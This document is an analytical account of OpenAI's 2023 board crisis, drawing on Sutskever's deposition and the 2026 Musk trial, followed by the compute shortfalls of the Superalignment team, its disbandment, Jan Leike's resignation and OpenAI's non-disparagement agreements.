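Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. One or all of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". When asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

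Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. So did many of the stories:

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with the OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap | No, he never spoke to Lightcap |
| Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | No, he never asked Brockman |
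| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, thought about the Deployment Safety Board | Murati, with screenshots | No, he never spoke to Kwon |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own experience | He was directly involved |

Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has disputed the first of these claims, denying that the company fired Altman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not checked the claim about Brockman with Brockman, he said it had not occurred to him.

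The third claim matters most for safety, because it concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that November. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge". His memo named people the directors might want to question, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not recall discussing this with the other directors.

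This weakens the case against Altman without refuting it. Sutskever said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view, and screenshots of messages are better evidence than gossip. But Sutskever's claims often came from Murati, so in those cases the two are not independent witnesses.

Before the deposition, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his commentary *OpenAI #12* that the directors either had a duty to fire Altman or were "outright lying about what happened". The deposition suggests another possibility, that they sincerely believed a set of accusations without having looked into all of them. Mowshowitz also faults the board for botching the firing. Sutskever partly agrees, having called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

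### A plan at least a year old

Sutskever rushed the removal of Altman, but he had been thinking about it for at least a year, so since at least November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said that "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The disputes of autumn 2023 may have persuaded the other directors, but they cannot have first turned Sutskever against Altman.

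Sutskever's testimony also complicates Toner's account. She said that Altman was furious about a paper she had co-written in October 2023, which described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's, and that he then lied to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever testified that he too had found the paper strange, and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed her removal with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. Altman may still have lied about it, but he was not alone in wanting her removed. A few weeks later, Sutskever and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

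Sutskever's testimony about his change of heart fits Hao's explanation fairly well. He said he had not been worried about losing his shares. He also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at the time his answer was "definitely" no. Little evidence supports Al-Sibai's suggestion that he was trying to save his skin.

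When Sutskever testified, his financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Both gave him reason to go easy on OpenAI, so his criticisms of Altman deserve more weight than what he left unsaid.

### The call with Anthropic

The weekend after the firing, the board considered handing OpenAI to Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The Information reported at the time that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic and that Dario Amodei had declined.

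The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodei siblings. Sutskever recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were much more supportive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

OpenAI's lawyer traced the personal connections with some care. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, which Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had helped to create. The proposal looks more like something the directors improvised after dismissing a chief executive with no credible replacement than a takeover by the safety camp, though someone at OpenAI could understandably have suspected one. It came after the firing and collapsed within days. If Anthropic's friends had been planning to seize OpenAI, they would surely have dealt with the practical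 obstacles beforehand. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, also wanted nothing to do with Anthropic.

### The trial

Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying a commitment to keep the lab a nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and Sutskever, Toner, Murati and Altman testified. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. PBS reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. The judge suggested that he would find it hard to overturn a finding about when the time limit expired, according to Fortune (2026).

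The verdict therefore says nothing about whether Altman lied to his board. OpenAI won because of the date on which Musk filed his complaint.

### Safety or honesty?

Four days after Altman's dismissal, it was natural to see it as the result of an ideological conflict. Hao and Warzel wrote that month that ChatGPT had worsened OpenAI's "already present ideological rifts", in a passage quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. They had spoken to ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. The book also describes the conflict as ideological. Hao ends her chapter on the Doomers and Boomers by writing that the clash between their "polarized ideologies" would soon threaten to tear OpenAI apart.

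The people who fired Altman mostly describe distrust of him and problems with his management, rather than a dispute over safety. Toner, who has spoken of a "pattern of behavior", said in 2024 that after years of it, all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Most of the episodes in Sutskever's memo that came up in the published testimony were about managing people: rivalries that Altman encouraged, decisions he would not make, and retaliation against Murati for her feedback. Only the GPT-4 Turbo episode concerned a safety procedure.

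The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion. It investigated the dismissal on behalf of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two directors who joined the board when Altman returned. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI didn't publish the evidence, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed it. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

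WilmerHale's finding seems to conflict with the complaints about the Deployment Safety Board. Perhaps the directors never thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, and objected to Altman misleading people about whether it had to be reviewed. Toner's trial testimony supports this reading. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that she compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Skipping such a crude review may not have made the public much less safe. But the directors relied on Altman to tell them what OpenAI was building, and they had little reason to trust him about serious risks if he would mislead people about a minor one.

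The directors fired Altman over his honesty and management, and they thought these problems mattered so much because of safety. Sutskever connected the two when he said that Altman's conduct did not serve the goal of building AGI safely. The directors would probably have kept a chief executive who moved just as fast but whose word they believed. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the four shared a view on how quickly to develop AI, and they disagreed about whether the company should survive. Hao's detailed reporting on Sutskever's loss of faith fits the sworn evidence better than her broader account of a conflict between two ideologies.

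Sutskever seems to have lowered his hopes of finding the right person to control AGI. In the deposition he said that whoever ends up in charge of it will most likely be very good at handling power, and that a saint would find it very hard to get the job. He compared it to choosing between politicians.

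## 2024: the end of the Superalignment team and Jan Leike's departure

Sutskever had been leading the Superalignment team for four months with Jan Leike, previously OpenAI's head of alignment, when he voted to fire Altman in November 2023. The two had given themselves four years to work out how people could control machines much smarter than humans. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after it was formed.

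### What the team was for

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way to control it. The company's main method for making models behave was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which depends on people judging a model's answers. People can tell when a chatbot's answer is rude, but they probably can't tell whether a huge program written by a far more intelligent system contains a hidden flaw, so the training would reward work that merely looked good.

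They planned to build an AI about as capable as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do the research. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems. The team would also study whether what a model learned on tasks people could check carried over to tasks they couldn't. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model, and it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

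In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine more capable than themselves. More ambitious ideas needed more computing power.

### The compute pledge

OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "To date" limited the pledge to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of how much it acquired later. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", and not to the Superalignment team alone. Lawfare, like many others, described the pledge as 20 percent of the company's computing resources, which made it sound larger and more definite than it was.

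It set no timetable either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. This person offered three possible readings. They differ a great deal if one unit stands for a year's use of 1% of the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023:

| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of the first three years | Units in the fourth year | Total |
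|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% or 2% a year, then the rest | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until the summer of 2026 and still kept its word.

Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. It received a share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra capacity between budgets, managers routinely refused. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in April 2026 put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

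That figure doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its literal promise. If the figure is a share of all the computing power OpenAI was using at the time, and that power had doubled since July 2023, it would be worth two to four units a year, not far below the middle reading. OpenAI closed the team less than a quarter of the way through the four years.

The refusals are harder to defend. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have told the people planning the research. Leike had expected a lot. When OpenAI launched the team, he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and outsiders can't tell how much compute other groups spent on the same problem.

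Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble grew worse after the board's fight with Altman, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true. The team was only four months old when the board fired Altman, and it then lost Sutskever, the one member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute.

The people who refused the team's requests do not fit neatly into two camps. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its requests had failed, and Murati helped make the decisions. Murati had also supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo against Altman. She evidently thought Altman was a bad chief executive but did not think Sutskever's team should have the computers it wanted.

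### The months after Altman's return

According to Pedro Doria's wiki summary of Hao's account, the Safety clan was much weaker after The Blip. Sutskever no longer came to the office, the new board supported Altman, and the employees most worried about catastrophe began leaving in larger numbers. Some reports said Sutskever was still leading his team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving.

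Hao reports that Altman's attempt to raise money for an AI chip venture drove some of the remaining safety staff closer to leaving. More chips would give every lab more compute and speed up the race between them. When employees confronted him, Altman weighed the danger of going faster against the chance of miraculous cures. They found this glib, though effective altruists use the same kind of expected-value argument. They disagreed over how large the risks and benefits were, and over whether one company should take that gamble on everyone's behalf.

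Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o, a model that could listen and talk in a strikingly human way. Altman and Brockman wanted to launch it before Google's annual developer conference. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Hao writes that this schedule left little time for preparedness testing, which checks new models for dangerous capabilities, and that an internal memo called the rush irresponsible.

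OpenAI presented GPT-4o the same week in May 2024 that Sutskever and Leike resigned. At a staff meeting on 15 May, Altman said the company was in effect entering the AGI era and would need tighter security and closer relations with governments. He added that this did not mean slowing down products or research.

### Leike's reasons

Sutskever publicly expressed confidence in OpenAI when he left. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) contrasts his statement with Leike's much angrier farewell. On Friday 17 May, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat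 to shiny products". The Decoder also quotes his complaint that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

Leike then joined Anthropic, Fortune reports. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* named OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as the apparent new head of the team's work, and Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist, replacing Sutskever.

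Leike's complaint about resources deserves weight because several people told Kahn much the same thing and Leike made it under his own name. On its own, it would prove little, since the head of a research team nearly always wants more resources.

Sutskever supported Leike two years later, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". He had led the team, so he was hardly impartial, but he also owned about $7 billion of OpenAI and had nothing to gain by embarrassing it. The team's long-term focus may help explain why it fared so badly, since research that might matter in several years had to compete with products that would launch in weeks. Sutskever understood the commercial side too, and told the court that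 "if there's no funding, there is no big computer."

### The exit agreements

Leike's posts drew attention to how few others who left had spoken up, and Vox soon reported a likely reason. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they broke it or acknowledged that the clause existed, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Employees also heard that they would lose the equity if they refused to sign.

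Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Hao centers this part of the book on him because he was willing to give up a life-changing sum for the right to speak. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

Altman wrote on X that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already changing its paperwork. The company then told former employees that it would never cancel vested equity and would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses. If it kept to this, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity.

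According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Hao writes that further reporting suggested executives had known more about the documents than they first admitted, and that Altman conceded to staff that the problem was older and broader than the leadership had claimed. This meant that his first account, given six months after the board fired him for a lack of candour, was incomplete, but it was not an admission that he personally knew about the clause.

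The agreements also affect how to read other comments about OpenAI from those months. A former employee's silence is poor evidence of contentment, and Sutskever's friendly farewell may be weak evidence of what he thought. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their equity.

### OpenAI's case for spreading the work

In reply, Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They described an approach based on rigorous testing, strong security, a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing the models it was developing, and less on theories about how to make future ones safe.

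There is a reasonable case for working this way. A separate safety team may have little influence over what the rest of the company builds, as the Superalignment team found. Researchers who work alongside the people training a new model can find problems earlier and get the newest hardware. OpenAI had also said from the beginning that other teams would work on alignment, and that Superalignment would add to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safe.

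But OpenAI had founded the team on the argument that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". If that was right in July 2023, better testing of current models could not replace the research, and Altman and Brockman did not explain what had changed. It also isn't quite fair to the team to contrast testing with theory, since its founders had planned from the start to study the problem through experiments on existing models.

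The GPT-4o launch also weakens OpenAI's case. A company that relies on testing each model before release needs to give the testers enough time. If Hao's account of the schedule is accurate, OpenAI cut this safety testing short in the same month that Altman and Brockman promised more of it.

The staff figures suggest that much of the older work shrank. William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who both worked on Superalignment, had left before Leike, according to Fortune's (2024) report on the two resignations. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He had left four months earlier and was a critic, so his figure is an informed estimate rather than an official count. Also in August, Schulman left for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to focus on alignment.

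Later teams did not last long. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness group, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. It disbanded another group, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety that year, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. The reply is weak evidence about what OpenAI's researchers do, but less than three years earlier the company had used the words "human extinction" to recruit for the Superalignment team.

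### Who lost

The team's closure suggests that the people who put catastrophic risk first had lost the power to make OpenAI do so. Lawfare went further in May 2024, arguing that the best explanation was that OpenAI had stopped taking this risk seriously. The evidence does not establish that. Managers who take a risk seriously can still decide that it is far off or that another team would handle it better, and they can also be angry with Sutskever for trying to remove their chief executive.

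Big Think introduced its interview with Hao by describing an ideological rift that Altman's side won. If that side was the people who wanted to ship products, its leaders did not stay together for long. Within months of the Superalignment team's closure, Brockman went on leave, and Murati, McGrew and another research leader, Barret Zoph, resigned in quick succession. The two executives whom Kahn's sources connected with the refusal of compute were gone by the end of the year.

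This fits Hao's interpretation late in the book. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, she describes employees starting to wonder, during the row over equity, whether the directors who fired Altman had been right. They now saw the quarrel as a dispute about Altman's habit of gathering power and telling people part of the truth, as well as a clash between Boomers and Doomers. In her final chapter, she concludes that OpenAI had become his empire. She treats the departures of safety researchers and product executives as signs of strain in it, and rejects the company's description of the later exits as amicable and well timed.

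Hao also reports that OpenAI tried to bring Sutskever back after the scandals of May. He was willing to consider returning if the company would seriously address its internal problems, but leadership politics ended the attempt within a day. So even then he had not decided that OpenAI was beyond repair, or that careful people could not work at a commercial company.

In June 2024 Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. This removed the product pressure that Leike had complained about, but it also added another lab to the race, which could increase the pressure to rush safety work. By Hao's account, OpenAI had hurried GPT-4o through its safety tests partly to respond to strong new models from Anthropic, where Leike now worked.
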